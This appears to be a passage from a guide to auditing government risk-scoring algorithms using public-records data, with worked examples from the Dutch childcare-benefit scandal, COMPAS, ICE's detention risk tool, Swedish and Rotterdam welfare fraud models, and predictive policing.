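The Institute demanded data on everyone who had received the benefit in 2014 and 2018, 527,838 people in the first year and 664,036 in the second. It counted people as being of foreign origin if they had a foreign or second nationality, or had immigrated after 1 January 1989. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022) gives the results, including these:

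| What happened to recipients | Foreign origin | Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the checks studied, 2014 | 21.38% | 11.03% |
| Any of the checks studied, 2018 | 23.02% | 18.33% |
| Selected by the risk-scoring algorithm, 2014 | 2.69% | 0.33% |
| Selected by the risk-scoring algorithm, 2018 | 0.91% | 0.16% |
| Labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence, 2014 | 3.25% | 0.48% |

The Institute reported that recipients of foreign origin faced checks "2.19 times more often" in 2014. That figure is an odds ratio, which divides the number of people checked by the number not checked in each group, then divides one result by the other. The shares of people checked in the two groups were 21.38% and 11.03%, a ratio of 1.94, so "about twice as often" is more accurate. The two measures are close when an event is rare, as with selection by the algorithm, where the odds ratio was 8.39 and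 the simple ratio is about 8.2.

European courts accept this kind of comparison as evidence of indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. The percentage affected must be considerably higher in one group, or higher by a smaller but persistent margin. At this stage, complainants don't need to prove intent or explain the gap. The Institute therefore presumed indirect discrimination in the individual complaints, and the benefits office had to disprove it or justify its methods.

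By November 2024 the Institute had published six rulings. The government told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Heite (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (2024) that all six found prohibited indirect discrimination and none found direct discrimination. The group figures shifted the burden of proof to the benefits office, which lost the cases because it failed to show that it needed such harsh methods.

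The Institute compared people by origin, according to its own report, although Zaccour and colleagues cite the case as an audit based solely on confusion matrices for gender groups. The Institute published only group figures, but it calculated them from individual records on laptops at the tax authority. With these records it could separate recipients by sex, number of children or type of childcare, and it found that the gap between origin groups did not disappear. In 2014, for example, the office checked 23.15% of women of foreign origin and 12.25% of women of Dutch origin. The Institute had not requested income data, so it could not check whether income explained part of the gap.

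In 2014 the Dutch tax office applied the "intent or gross negligence" label to parents of foreign origin almost seven times as often as to others. A public-records request could ask for the percentages behind this comparison, but they would not explain any individual decision. The tax office was still refusing to release documents that explained why individual parents had received the label, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Parents in Dutch child benefits affair penalised again* (2026).

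### Testing what incomplete data do to an audit

The Dutch figures covered every recipient in two years. Requesters often get less, so Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to see how poor data affect the result. They used two public datasets:

- **Georgia parole records.** These cover 25,835 people released from prison between 2013 and 2015. The model predicted who would reoffend within three years, and the audit compared Black and White people.
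- **New York survey records.** These cover 221,702 people on low incomes between 2015 and 2018. The model predicted who had public health insurance, so that an agency could direct help to people without it. The audit compared White people with a combined group of Black and Native American people.

The researchers trained a model on 70% of each dataset and audited it with the other 30%, repeating this with 100 random splits. They used the complete audit data to calculate a range of plausible values for the gap between groups, and treated that range as the correct answer. They then degraded the audit data in five ways and measured how often the new estimates fell within the range. They also created versions with a very large gap by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

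This table gives averages across both datasets, both sizes of gap and three measures of disparity, for audits that had the model's predictions:

| Problem with the audit data | Milder case | Estimates in range | Worse case | Estimates in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer rows | 30% of rows kept | 68% | 3% kept | 22% |
| Missing predictors | 1 of 18 removed | 60% | 12 of 18 removed | 15% |
| Blank values in the disadvantaged group | 1% blank | 72% | 20% blank | 6% |
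| Random noise added to group totals | Less noise (ε = 0.1) | 95% | More noise (ε = 0.05) | 84% |
| Synthetic rows instead of real ones | Best program | 9% | Worst program | 4% |

An estimate outside the range may still point to the right group, so these percentages are not rates of wrong conclusions. But when the true gap in selection rates was seven percentage points, 25% of samples of 500 people and over 10% of samples of 1,000 pointed to the wrong group. In the Georgia case, an auditor using one of the samples that pointed to the wrong group would have concluded that the model was harsher on White people when it was harsher on Black people.

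Those reversal rates are higher than a textbook calculation for a single random sample would suggest. For a model that flags about 70% of people, as the Georgia model did, the calculation gives a reversal rate of roughly 1% with a sample of 1,000 and 5% with a sample of 500. The simulated estimates probably varied more because the researchers retrained the model for each split and resampled the data, whereas a requester usually audits one fixed system. The size of the gap also matters, since reversals were very unlikely when it was large.

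Missing predictors are inputs the model uses, such as age or past convictions, that aren't in the released file. They matter if the auditor has to run the model on that file or build a copy, because one important missing predictor could hide a large gap. But if the file already contains the system's own scores or flags, removing other columns doesn't change the three measures. A group that protects privacy by requesting only gender, flag and outcome can therefore still do a sound basic test.

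The researchers also blanked out values in the five most important predictors, but only for the disadvantaged group. The blanks made a gap appear where the model had treated the groups about equally, and made large gaps look slightly smaller. An auditor can detect this problem by counting the blanks for each group, but if an entire column is missing, the auditor may not realise it without a list of the model's predictors.

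### Noisy totals and synthetic records

Group totals stayed reliable even after the researchers added random noise through differential privacy, a method that limits how much anyone can learn from published figures about whether a particular person is in the data. A lower setting of epsilon (ε) adds more noise. With an epsilon of 0.5, each count changes by two people on average. ClaimCheck's 70 mistaken flags on claimants born abroad might become 68 or 73, which would hardly affect the false positive rate.

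Noise matters more in small groups. Zaccour and colleagues found that a sample of 1,000 needed an epsilon of about 0.5 for reliable results, while 0.05 was enough for samples above 5,000. An agency could add noise instead of hiding small counts. In the invented Mill district example, where ClaimCheck flagged 8 of 40 claimants, a typical change of two would give a rate between 15% and 25%. Residents would probably still see that the district's rate was the highest in the city, though an unusually large change could hide that.

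Synthetic data performed much worse. These are artificial records that a program generates to resemble the real ones, so an agency can release rows without releasing anyone's actual details. The researchers tried four such programs, using each to generate 100 sets of records per dataset. When the real data showed a gap, the synthetic data made it look smaller. Data from one program, PrivBayes, consistently made the model appear to treat the groups equally, even when the gap was very large. A requester who is offered synthetic rows would do better to ask for real totals with noise added.

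Audits that relied on a copy of the model worked about as well as audits with the model's own predictions when both tested the same number of people. But training the copy used 70% of the auditor's data. In the Georgia case, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records for 90% of the estimates to fall within the range. The researchers also gave the auditor the right model type and settings, which an agency that withholds scores may not disclose.

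The simulations tested each problem separately, but a real release can have several at once. In the simulations, the auditor also knew everyone's race and whether each prediction had come true. Agencies often have neither piece of information, so even a complete copy of their files wouldn't supply it.

### Outcomes for investigated people only

Most agencies investigate only some of the people they score. If the city had checked only the claimants ClaimCheck flagged, its records would look like this:

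| Group | Flagged and overpaid | Flagged and paid correctly | Not flagged, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 180 | 70 | 750 |
| Born in the country | 60 | 45 | 895 |

The auditor can still calculate the selection rate and the share of correct flags, but not the false positive rate, because nobody knows how many of the unflagged people the city had paid correctly. Assuming that it had paid all of them correctly would understate the false positive rates, giving 8.5% and 4.8% instead of the true 10% and 5%.

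The auditor can, however, calculate what it would take to reverse the comparison. The city would need to have overpaid at least 413 of the 895 unflagged claimants born in the country (46%), even if it had overpaid none of the unflagged claimants born abroad. If that seems implausible, the auditor has good reason to think the false positive rate is higher for people born abroad, without knowing either rate exactly.

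An auditor can estimate the false positive rate better if investigators also check a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose they check a random 100 of the 750 unflagged claimants born abroad and find that the city had overpaid 16. The auditor can estimate that the city had overpaid about 16% of all 750, or 120 people, which puts the false positive rate for this group at 10%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is probably between 9% and 11%. An auditor could do this kind of calculation for the DWP's Advances Model if the department released the results of its random sample of low-scoring cases by group.

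Even the outcomes an agency records may be wrong. The Dutch benefits office automatically applied the "intent or gross negligence" label to anyone whose debt exceeded a set amount. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens reported that a later sample suggested about 94% of the labels were unjustified. An auditor who treated the label as proof of fraud would have counted many of the office's mistakes as correct predictions. Rearrest records have a similar weakness, because they partly reflect where police look. For that reason, Zaccour and colleagues used the selection rate, which doesn't depend on recorded outcomes, as their main measure for Georgia.

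### Race or disability never recorded

An auditor can't compare groups if the data doesn't show who belongs to them. A benefits office may record age and gender but not ethnicity, or know about a disability only if the claimant receives a payment for it. A missing disability entry could then mean that the person isn't disabled or that nobody asked.

Auditors sometimes guess a person's ethnicity from a surname or postcode. Wrong guesses mix the groups and can hide part of the gap in selection rates. Suppose ClaimCheck's records don't show where people were born, and the auditor guesses from surnames, getting 80% right in each group. The group labelled "born abroad" then contains 800 people who were and 200 who weren't. Its apparent selection rate is 22.1% and the other group's is 13.4%, so the gap appears to be 8.7 percentage points when it is really 14.5. This assumes the mistakes are unrelated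 to whom the system flags. If investigators pick people with foreign-sounding surnames, guesses based on surnames could exaggerate the gap instead.

The Dutch institute had nationality and immigration data, but these were also imperfect measures of origin. People with only Dutch nationality counted as being of Dutch origin even if they were born in the Netherlands to immigrant parents or had immigrated before 1989. According to the Tweede Kamer, the institute extended the presumption of discrimination in later rulings to people with a foreign surname or a child of non-Dutch origin.

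Collecting more personal data would make audits easier, but it also gives an agency more information it could misuse. The Dutch privacy regulator found that the benefits office had unlawfully recorded people's second nationalities, but the Institute needed data on second nationality to measure the disparity. One compromise is for a national statistics office to match the agency's decisions to data the office already holds and publish only group totals. Statistics Netherlands found that almost half of the applicants officially recognised as victims of the childcare-benefit scandal had been born abroad. To calculate a selection rate, it would also need to know how many of the people who weren't victims had been born abroad.

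Volunteers can also supply their ethnicity or disability status with their records. As with pooled subject access requests, though, the gap between groups may be different among volunteers than among all claimants.

### The minimum to request

For a basic disparity test, a group needs the number of people scored and the number flagged, separately for each group it wants to compare. These give the selection rates, which were the central evidence in the Dutch case. A request for a few more counts and some documentation makes a much better test possible:

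| What to request | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The number scored and flagged in each group, as counts rather than percentages | Selection rates, and a check on whether the groups are large enough |
| The number of flagged people investigated, and what investigators found | The share of flags that were correct |
| The same results for any random checks of people the system didn't flag | An estimate of the false positive rate |
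| The number of people whose group or outcome is unknown, divided into flagged and unflagged | A check on whether missing data could explain the gap |
| The period, model version, cut-off for a flag, and meaning of each group and outcome | A comparison of like with like |
| A description of any rounding, noise or hidden counts | An estimate of how far the figures could be off |

If privacy permits, it is better to request one row per score, with the group, score, flag, outcome and a unique identifier for each person. The auditor can then check the agency's totals and try other cut-offs.

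The request should cover everyone the system scored. If the agency will release only a sample, Zaccour and colleagues advise having at least several hundred people in each group, and more if some of their data are missing. The agency should draw the sample at random from everyone scored. With a file of only flagged people, an auditor can check whether the flags were correct but can't calculate how often the system flagged each group.

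## Audits based on records of scores and outcomes

The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, gave ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, the COMPAS scores of everyone the office had assessed over two years. COMPAS is a commercial product that rates how likely a person is to reoffend, and Broward used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, ProPublica used the scores to test whether COMPAS made the same mistakes about Black and White defendants.

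### COMPAS in Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica chose Broward County because it was large, used the score before trial, and was in a state with strong records laws. Its public-records request produced scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. It did not have the formula used to calculate the scores.

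The file also had no information on who reoffended, so the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, obtained jail records from the sheriff, and matched both to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. If the sheriff had replaced names with unique identifiers, as the ACLU asked ICE to do, the reporters could not have matched the scores to court records.

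ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and it treated 5 and above as a prediction that the person would reoffend, because the vendor's guide said supervision agencies paid more attention to medium and high scores. These are its counts for the two largest groups:

| Group | Within two years | Rated low | Rated medium or high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
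| Black | Not rearrested | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black | Rearrested | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White | Not rearrested | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White | Rearrested | 461 | 505 | 966 |

COMPAS's overestimates and underestimates of risk both favoured White defendants. Among people whom police did not rearrest, it had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of White defendants. Among those whom police did rearrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants as low risk, compared with 48% of White defendants.

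ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than White defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later record. But the size of this gap varies between defendants. ProPublica's published model gives 45% for a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no earlier offences and isn't rearrested, and about 26% for the same man with five earlier offences.

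A less publicized finding from the same data was that an estimated 47.5% of the women COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending. The vendor sold a separate test for women, but Broward didn't use it.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and now trades as Equivant, defended the score with a different measure: how often a given rating proved correct. That rate was similar for Black and White defendants. In ProPublica's own counts, police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the White defendants whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk.

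Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why these findings are compatible. The false positive rate follows from three other quantities:

false positive rate = (people rearrested ÷ people not rearrested) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × share of reoffenders flagged

The false positive rate in Broward is 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 45%, for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523, or 23%, for White defendants. The first number in each calculation depends on the share of defendants police rearrested, which was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

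If 61% of COMPAS's flags had been correct in each group, and it had flagged 63% of the reoffenders in each, the false positive rates would still have been about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. The difference in rearrest rates alone would therefore have produced about three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica found. The rest arose mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White ones.

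Any risk score with imperfect predictions faces this conflict when rearrest rates differ between groups. It can't have both the same share of correct flags in each group and the same rates of false positives and false negatives. A 2017 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* found that COMPAS had nearly equal shares of correct flags at cut-offs of 4 and above, but that its error rates differed between the groups at every cut-off in the high-risk range.

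COMPAS could still be unfair despite this result. Chouldechova pointed out that a score without predictive bias can still harm one group more than another, depending on how officials use it. If judges keep people in jail because of a medium score, they will jail a larger share of Black than white defendants who would not have reoffended. Rearrests also depend partly on where police look for crime, which affects how accurate the score appears.

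Because ProPublica published its data, other researchers could check it for errors. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year limit correctly to people without a new arrest but not to reoffenders, so it kept too many reoffenders. The mistake inflated the rearrest rates, including those in the calculation above, and the share of flags that proved correct. It didn't change the false positive rate, which counts only people whom police didn't rearrest. ProPublica's main finding was therefore more reliable than its dataset, which hundreds of later papers used to test their own methods.

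Zaccour and colleagues blame disputes like this one largely on auditors' limited access to systems. Better access would have prevented the matching errors and might have shown which questions in the COMPAS questionnaire widened the gap. But it could not have settled the main argument, because Northpointe and ProPublica mostly agreed on the numbers and disagreed about which kind of unfairness mattered.

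*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, compares more than 10,000 Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS to examine how judges used the scores in sentencing, not in pretrial release. Judges became less likely to confine people with low scores and more likely to confine people with high ones. Overall, confinement fell for both Black and White defendants, but it fell further for White defendants, so the racial gap widened. Whether someone supports the score on this evidence could reasonably depend on whether they care more about reducing imprisonment or about equal treatment.

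*County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025), a survey by OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office, found that 22 of 33 county programs used risk assessments in 2024. The programs reported using ten different tools. The report names nine of them, and COMPAS isn't one of the nine, though it could be the tenth.

### How ICE's risk score changed

ICE's Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), the source of the ratings in the ACLU's request, rates each arrested immigrant's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high. It then makes a recommendation about detention, which an officer and a supervisor can accept or override. According to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022), the Department of Homeland Security adopted the RCA in 2012 partly to reduce detention.

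In autumn 2014 the law professor Kate Evans, the political scientist Robert Koulish and three colleagues sent the department five requests for the scoring rules, the rules for deciding when detention was mandatory, and information on the treatment of vulnerable people and the tool's results. The department answered that it had "no records responsive" to the requests for the scoring and mandatory-detention rules, although it had already described the tool to Congress and the press, and officers across the country were using it.

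Evans and Koulish (2020) describe in *Manipulating Risk* how they got past that answer. A law firm represented them without charge through the appeals and a federal lawsuit. The two sides signed a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before a new administration took office, and then argued over whether the department was complying with it. The requesters eventually received the scoring rules and every change to them, training manuals, summary results for 1.4 million assessments and detailed results for 2,500. They had also asked for the evidence behind the choice of risk factors, but nothing they received showed where the factors came from.

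The scoring rules showed that the same person could get a different rating from one year to the next. Here is what happened to someone whose only offences were two traffic violations in the previous five years, excluding serious ones such as drunk driving:

| Period | Points for danger to the public | Highest score rated "low" | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to January 2014 | 4 | 4 | Low |
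| January 2014 to February 2015 | 4 | 3 | Medium |
| From February 2015 | 0 | 3 | Low |

The 2014 rating mattered because a medium danger score ruled out a recommendation of release. Other changes in January 2014 made the tool more lenient. The department gave people more credit for family ties and a stable home, and began recommending release for people with a low danger rating and a medium flight risk. The revision was partly meant to reduce how often supervisors overrode the tool, so a falling override rate might mean only that the department had adjusted the tool to agree with them.

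The flight-risk score changed most in February 2015, after President Obama announced new priorities for deportation. Anyone who had entered the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now received 14 points. A year earlier, three points had been enough for a high rating. The credit for having a spouse or child who was a US citizen shrank from three points to one.

Evans and Koulish argue that the score had come to measure enforcement priorities rather than risk, and that detaining people on that basis was unconstitutional. A recent arrival may well have fewer local ties and more reason to disappear, so the date of entry could have some predictive value. But the department would need data to justify 14 points, and it released none. Evans and Koulish put the files in a public repository, so others can check the rules against newer ICE data.

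### Release rates in New York

ICE changed the tool again in 2017 by removing its ability to recommend release. A complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* quotes a news report that bookings of immigrants with no criminal history tripled that year, to more than 43,000. An auditor can't isolate the tool's effect from bookings alone, because they also rise when ICE arrests more people. The auditor also needs to know how many people ICE released.

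The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked for those records in July 2018. ICE denied the request, and the group had to sue to get the data, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. The group received spreadsheets with the tool's recommendation and the final decision for each person ICE's New York City office had assessed.

David Hausman, a political scientist who had worked as an ACLU lawyer, analyzed three of the spreadsheets in *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), a statement for the people suing ICE. He combined them into a dataset of 20,433 decisions from January 2013 to September 2019 and counted how often the tool recommended release and how often ICE detained people without letting them post bond. This table uses those counts. "Low-risk" means a low rating for both flight and danger.

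| Year | Everyone: detained without bond | Low-risk people: tool recommended release | Low-risk people: detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 60% | 37% | 44% |
| 2014 | 60% | 71% | 35% |
| 2015 | 92% | 64% | 76% |
| 2016 | 94% | 73% | 58% |
| 2017 | 97% | 61% | 85% |
| 2018 | 99% | 0% | 97% |
| 2019 (to September) | 98% | 0% | 96% |

Hausman compares the whole period before 5 June 2017, when the tool last recommended release, with the period after it. ICE released or offered bond to about 29% of people before that date and fewer than 2% after. But in the yearly figures, most of the change had happened by 2015, under the previous administration. The tool stopped recommending bond on 13 February 2015, and the share of people detained without bond rose from 60% in 2014 to 92% that year.

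Stricter decisions may not explain all of the 2015 increase. ICE's New York office made half as many decisions that year as in 2014. If it had stopped arresting the kind of people it used to release, its detention rate would have risen even if it treated the people it arrested no differently. The scoring rules had also changed, so "low-risk" didn't mean quite the same thing in 2016 as in 2014.

The 2017 change affected low-risk people most. ICE detained 58% of them without bond in 2016 and 97% in 2018. They made up only 163 of the 3,288 cases in 2018, but they were the people the tool was supposed to keep out of detention.

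The counts also correct some of what both sides said about the tool. Headlines such as Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* oversimplify how the tool treated low-risk people. In 2018 and 2019, it referred 206 of the 233 low-risk cases to a supervisor without a recommendation and recommended detention in the other 27. Supervisors then chose detention almost every time. ICE's spokesman told Vice that the tool could still make recommendations about bond, but in New York it had made none in more than 11,000 cases since February 2015.

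### Did the tool cause the detentions?

A tool that never recommends release could be the reason officers stopped releasing people, or it could reflect a decision managers had already made. Hausman told the court that the change in recommendations "precipitated" the change in decisions. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), which used records the NYCLU obtained from ICE, found that officers began rejecting the tool's recommendations in February 2017, four months before ICE altered the software. On that account, the new administration's policy came first, and the June software change formalized it.

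*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) revisited the question with a better method, comparing decisions made just before and just after the recommendation suddenly disappeared. Releases fell by about half, from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. The people ICE arrested in the two periods were presumably much alike, and a gradual change in policy or in who was arrested would not easily explain such a sharp drop.

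Officers followed the tool's detention recommendations almost as often as before. When an officer ordered release against the tool's recommendation, supervisors became more likely to overrule the decision. So the tool seems to have had an effect of its own, even if officers had already begun to turn against release. An unannounced instruction to staff on the same day could produce the same pattern, and an auditor couldn't detect it from the scores and decisions alone.

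### A court order based on ICE's figures

The New York data led to a lawsuit and then to a steady supply of data that supported a second audit by 2025. In February 2020, the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defender's office, sued ICE over what they called its "No-Release Policy". A federal judge ordered ICE that year to resume considering each person individually, according to UCLA COVID Behind Bars' *Velesaca v. Decker*.

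ICE disputed the allegations but settled in March 2022. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) covers people arrested by the New York office who have not yet had a bond hearing. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) describes the terms. ICE promised not to adopt a blanket no-release policy. It also promised to train its officers, record the reasons for each initial decision on a worksheet, and send the other side quarterly reports on every arrest, but it did not promise any particular result.

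The reports were the most valuable part for anyone studying the system. Getting the first set of data had taken a denied request and a lawsuit, but ICE now had to supply figures every three months. The reports covered people arrested long after the original spreadsheets ended, so lawyers could check whether ICE had changed its practices as well as its promises.

The office's detention practice hadn't changed much. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the office released one person and offered bond to nobody, a detention rate of 99.8%, according to the plaintiffs' filing as summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). That rate implies roughly 500 decisions. Biden was president for all but the last few weeks of this period, so the practice had continued after the president whose officials removed the release option left office.

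In March 2025, the two groups asked the court to enforce the settlement. Newsday reported that Judge Alvin Hellerstein agreed that ICE was violating it and relied on the statistics to find that the New York office had not really changed its practices. The order also required continued monitoring of ICE until it complied, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

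A detention rate can't prove that officers ignored any one person's circumstances. Some of the 500 people may have had serious criminal records that would have led even a careful officer to detain them. But the settlement required ICE to consider factors such as family ties and time in the country, and it is hard to believe that honest consideration of those factors would favour detention in all but one case. This argument doesn't depend on having the scoring formula or internal emails.

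ICE then adopted a legal position that reduced the role any risk score could play in detention decisions. In July 2025 it told staff that a large class of immigrants must stay in detention without a bond hearing and could leave only through temporary permission called parole. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants* quotes the instruction. *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy* (Montoya-Galvez, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court in New York rejected the policy in April 2026, and that one of its judges called it the "broadest mass-detention-without-bond mandate in our Nation's history" in an opinion.

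### Sweden's social insurance agency

In Sweden, reporters got outcome data from a second agency after the first refused. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, uses machine learning to choose which benefit applications to investigate for fraud, including claims from parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked for information about the model and how it treated different groups. The agency withheld it, arguing that disclosure would help people avoid detection.

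The reporters then turned to the Inspectorate for Social Security, which oversees the agency and had collected data for an earlier review of the model. The inspectorate released figures on about 6,000 people whose applications the agency had picked for checks in 2017. The model had selected some of them, and others came from a random sample. The random cases made it possible to estimate error rates as well as selection rates.

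Lighthouse and Svenska Dagbladet published their results in November 2024 as *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*. The model flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree more often than others. It also wrongly flagged people in those groups more often. The agency said its system complied with Swedish law, and Amnesty International called on it to stop using the model.

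The data were seven years old at publication, and an agency can retrain a model several times in that period, so the audit is weaker evidence about the current model. But the agency had newer figures and chose not to release them, so it had little basis for objecting that the reporters' figures were out of date. Requesters elsewhere can use the same method by asking auditors, inspectorates and data protection regulators for material they collected from an agency.

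### Plainfield's crime predictions

The Markup's audit in Plainfield, New Jersey, tested predictions about places instead of people. The city's police had bought software from Geolitica (formerly PredPol) that predicted particular types of crime in small areas during particular shifts. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu compared 23,631 of these predictions, from February to December 2018, with crimes later reported to the police.

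Only part of the data came from the police. Reporters had followed links on the Los Angeles police website to an unsecured server, where they found the predictions for Plainfield and dozens of other places. To test the predictions fairly, they also needed to know where officers had patrolled, since the company said a patrol could prevent a predicted crime. Only two of 38 departments, including Plainfield's, provided that information.

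Sankin and Mattu analyzed predictions for places that officers had not patrolled. Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a percent. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. A police captain told them that the department had rarely used the software, if at all, and had dropped it. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and a larger police-technology company, SoundThinking, took on some of its staff and patents.

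Serious crimes are rare in any one small area during a single shift, so to judge a success rate of half a percent, a police department would also want to know how often a randomly chosen area would have matched. If one in a thousand would have, the software's predictions were several times better than chance but still almost useless for planning patrols. The success rate also doesn't show whether the software treated neighbourhoods unequally. An earlier investigation by The Markup and the news site Gizmodo had found that the software sent police disproportionately to Black, Latino and low-income areas in many of the 38 cities.

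### Los Angeles's scores for homeless people

The Markup's other audit examined the VI-SPDAT, a survey in which outreach workers in Los Angeles asked homeless people about their health, safety and history. People with higher scores had a better chance of getting subsidised housing. Colin Lecher and Maddy Varner analysed more than 130,000 of the surveys, from 2016 to 2021, and reported in February 2023 that White people received scores in the highest-priority range more often than Black and Latino people.

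The regional homelessness authority did not dispute that there was a problem and was already working with university researchers on a revised questionnaire. The consultancy that helped create the survey had announced in 2020 that it would phase the survey out.

This audit had no outcome comparable to a rearrest or a fraud finding. Nobody had independently measured how badly each person needed housing, so the reporters could compare scores but could not calculate how often the survey was wrong about each group. A lower average score for Black respondents would be accurate on the survey's own terms if they had fewer of the problems it asked about. They may also have had just as many problems but been less willing to tell a stranger about drug use, violence or mental illness. The two explanations call for different remedies, and the reporters could not tell from the scores alone which was correct.

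### Evidence about causes

All these audits compared a system's outputs without examining how it produced them. That is enough to prove a disparity if the records cover everyone the agency scored, and it may be enough to win a discrimination case, as in the Dutch childcare-benefit rulings. Fixing the system requires more information, because a disparity can come from the variables, the training data, the cut-off, the staff who enter the answers, or real differences between groups.

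| Audit | What the records could compare | A cause they could not separate out |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Errors by race, among everyone scored | Whether questionnaire answers or unequal policing widened the gap |
| ICE in New York | Recommendations and decisions before and after each change | Whether instructions to staff changed at the same time |
| Sweden | Errors by group, using a random sample | Which of the model's variables led to the extra flags |
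| Plainfield | Predictions and later crime reports | Whether the crimes happened elsewhere or went unreported |
| Los Angeles | Scores by race | Whether need or willingness to answer differed |

Adjusting for other characteristics is useful but has limits. ProPublica adjusted for age, sex and criminal history and still found a gap in COMPAS scores, so those factors don't fully explain it. But the company's questionnaire covered much more, and the released file didn't include the answers. A long criminal record may also result partly from where police patrol. An auditor who adjusts for it assumes that it reflects only the person's conduct, and may understate the unfairness as a result.

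The ICE records came closest to identifying a cause because the agency changed one part of the tool on a known date and kept recording decisions in the same way. Outsiders can't arrange such changes, but agencies regularly update models, move cut-offs and add variables. A requester can ask for the date and a description of every change, along with individual decisions from several months before and after each one. If an agency hasn't changed anything, the requester can try to obtain the model itself, as reporters did in Rotterdam.

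## Audits based on code, models and internal documents

An auditor who has a system's model file can score anyone, including hypothetical people. The auditor can also change one trait of a claimant and see whether the score changes, which isn't possible with outcome records alone. For a simple system, the formula and its weights are enough to do this. Zaccour and colleagues describe full access to a model, including its weights, as white-box access. With black-box access, an auditor can only enter information and read the result.

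### Changing one trait at a time

Suppose ClaimCheck, the invented fraud-scoring system, used only three variables. Everyone starts with 20 points. Women get 10 more, people who moved home in the past year get 15, and people behind on their rent get 10. The city investigates anyone with 40 points or more. It has scored 100 women and 100 men:

| Circumstances | Women | Men | Score for a woman | Score for a man |
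|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither moved nor behind on rent | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Moved | 10 | 10 | 45 | 35 |
| Behind on rent | 10 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Both | 10 | 30 | 55 | 45 |

ClaimCheck flags 30 women, each of whom has moved, fallen behind on rent or both. It also flags 30 men, all of whom have done both. An auditor with only the outcome records would see that it flagged 30% of each group and might conclude that gender made no difference.

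An auditor with the formula can make two copies of the file of 200 people, listing everyone as a woman in one and as a man in the other. ClaimCheck flags 80 people in the first copy and 40 in the second, so being a woman doubles the chance of a flag for people in otherwise identical circumstances. The outcome records did not show this because more of the men had both moved and fallen behind on rent.

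This test detects only traits that the formula uses directly. If the city replaced the 10 points for being a woman with 10 points for working part-time, changing someone's gender would no longer affect the score, but women would still score higher on average if they worked part-time more often than men. The test also can't show whether the city had overpaid women more often, so an auditor still needs the results of investigations to compare errors.

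### How Rotterdam's files came out

The consultancy Accenture helped Rotterdam build its welfare fraud model and promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", according to the Pulitzer Center guide. Richard Moti, a city alderman, told a Dutch broadcaster that there was no bias in the model's inputs or outputs. Lighthouse Reports could test these claims if it got the files.

Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city's first reply to an ordinary public-records request included the source code, performance evaluations, a handbook for its data scientists, and a list of the variables with the importance of each. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* covers this earlier stage of the investigation.

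Getting the model file took about another year. The city argued that fraudsters could use it to avoid checks, and the reporters replied that the model relied heavily on traits people can't easily change, above all age. The two sides also negotiated informally during the appeal. Officials made two agreements with the reporters and backed out of both. Under one, the city would have created synthetic training data, from which the reporters could have built an approximate copy of the model. Under the other, the reporters would have tested the real data on an offline computer in the city's basement and taken away only totals.

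An independent committee heard the appeal in September 2022. Its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model file as a PDF, although a model file can only be used in statistical software. Days later, the city invited the reporters to a meeting and agreed to release the file. The reporters believe they would never have received it without the informal talks.

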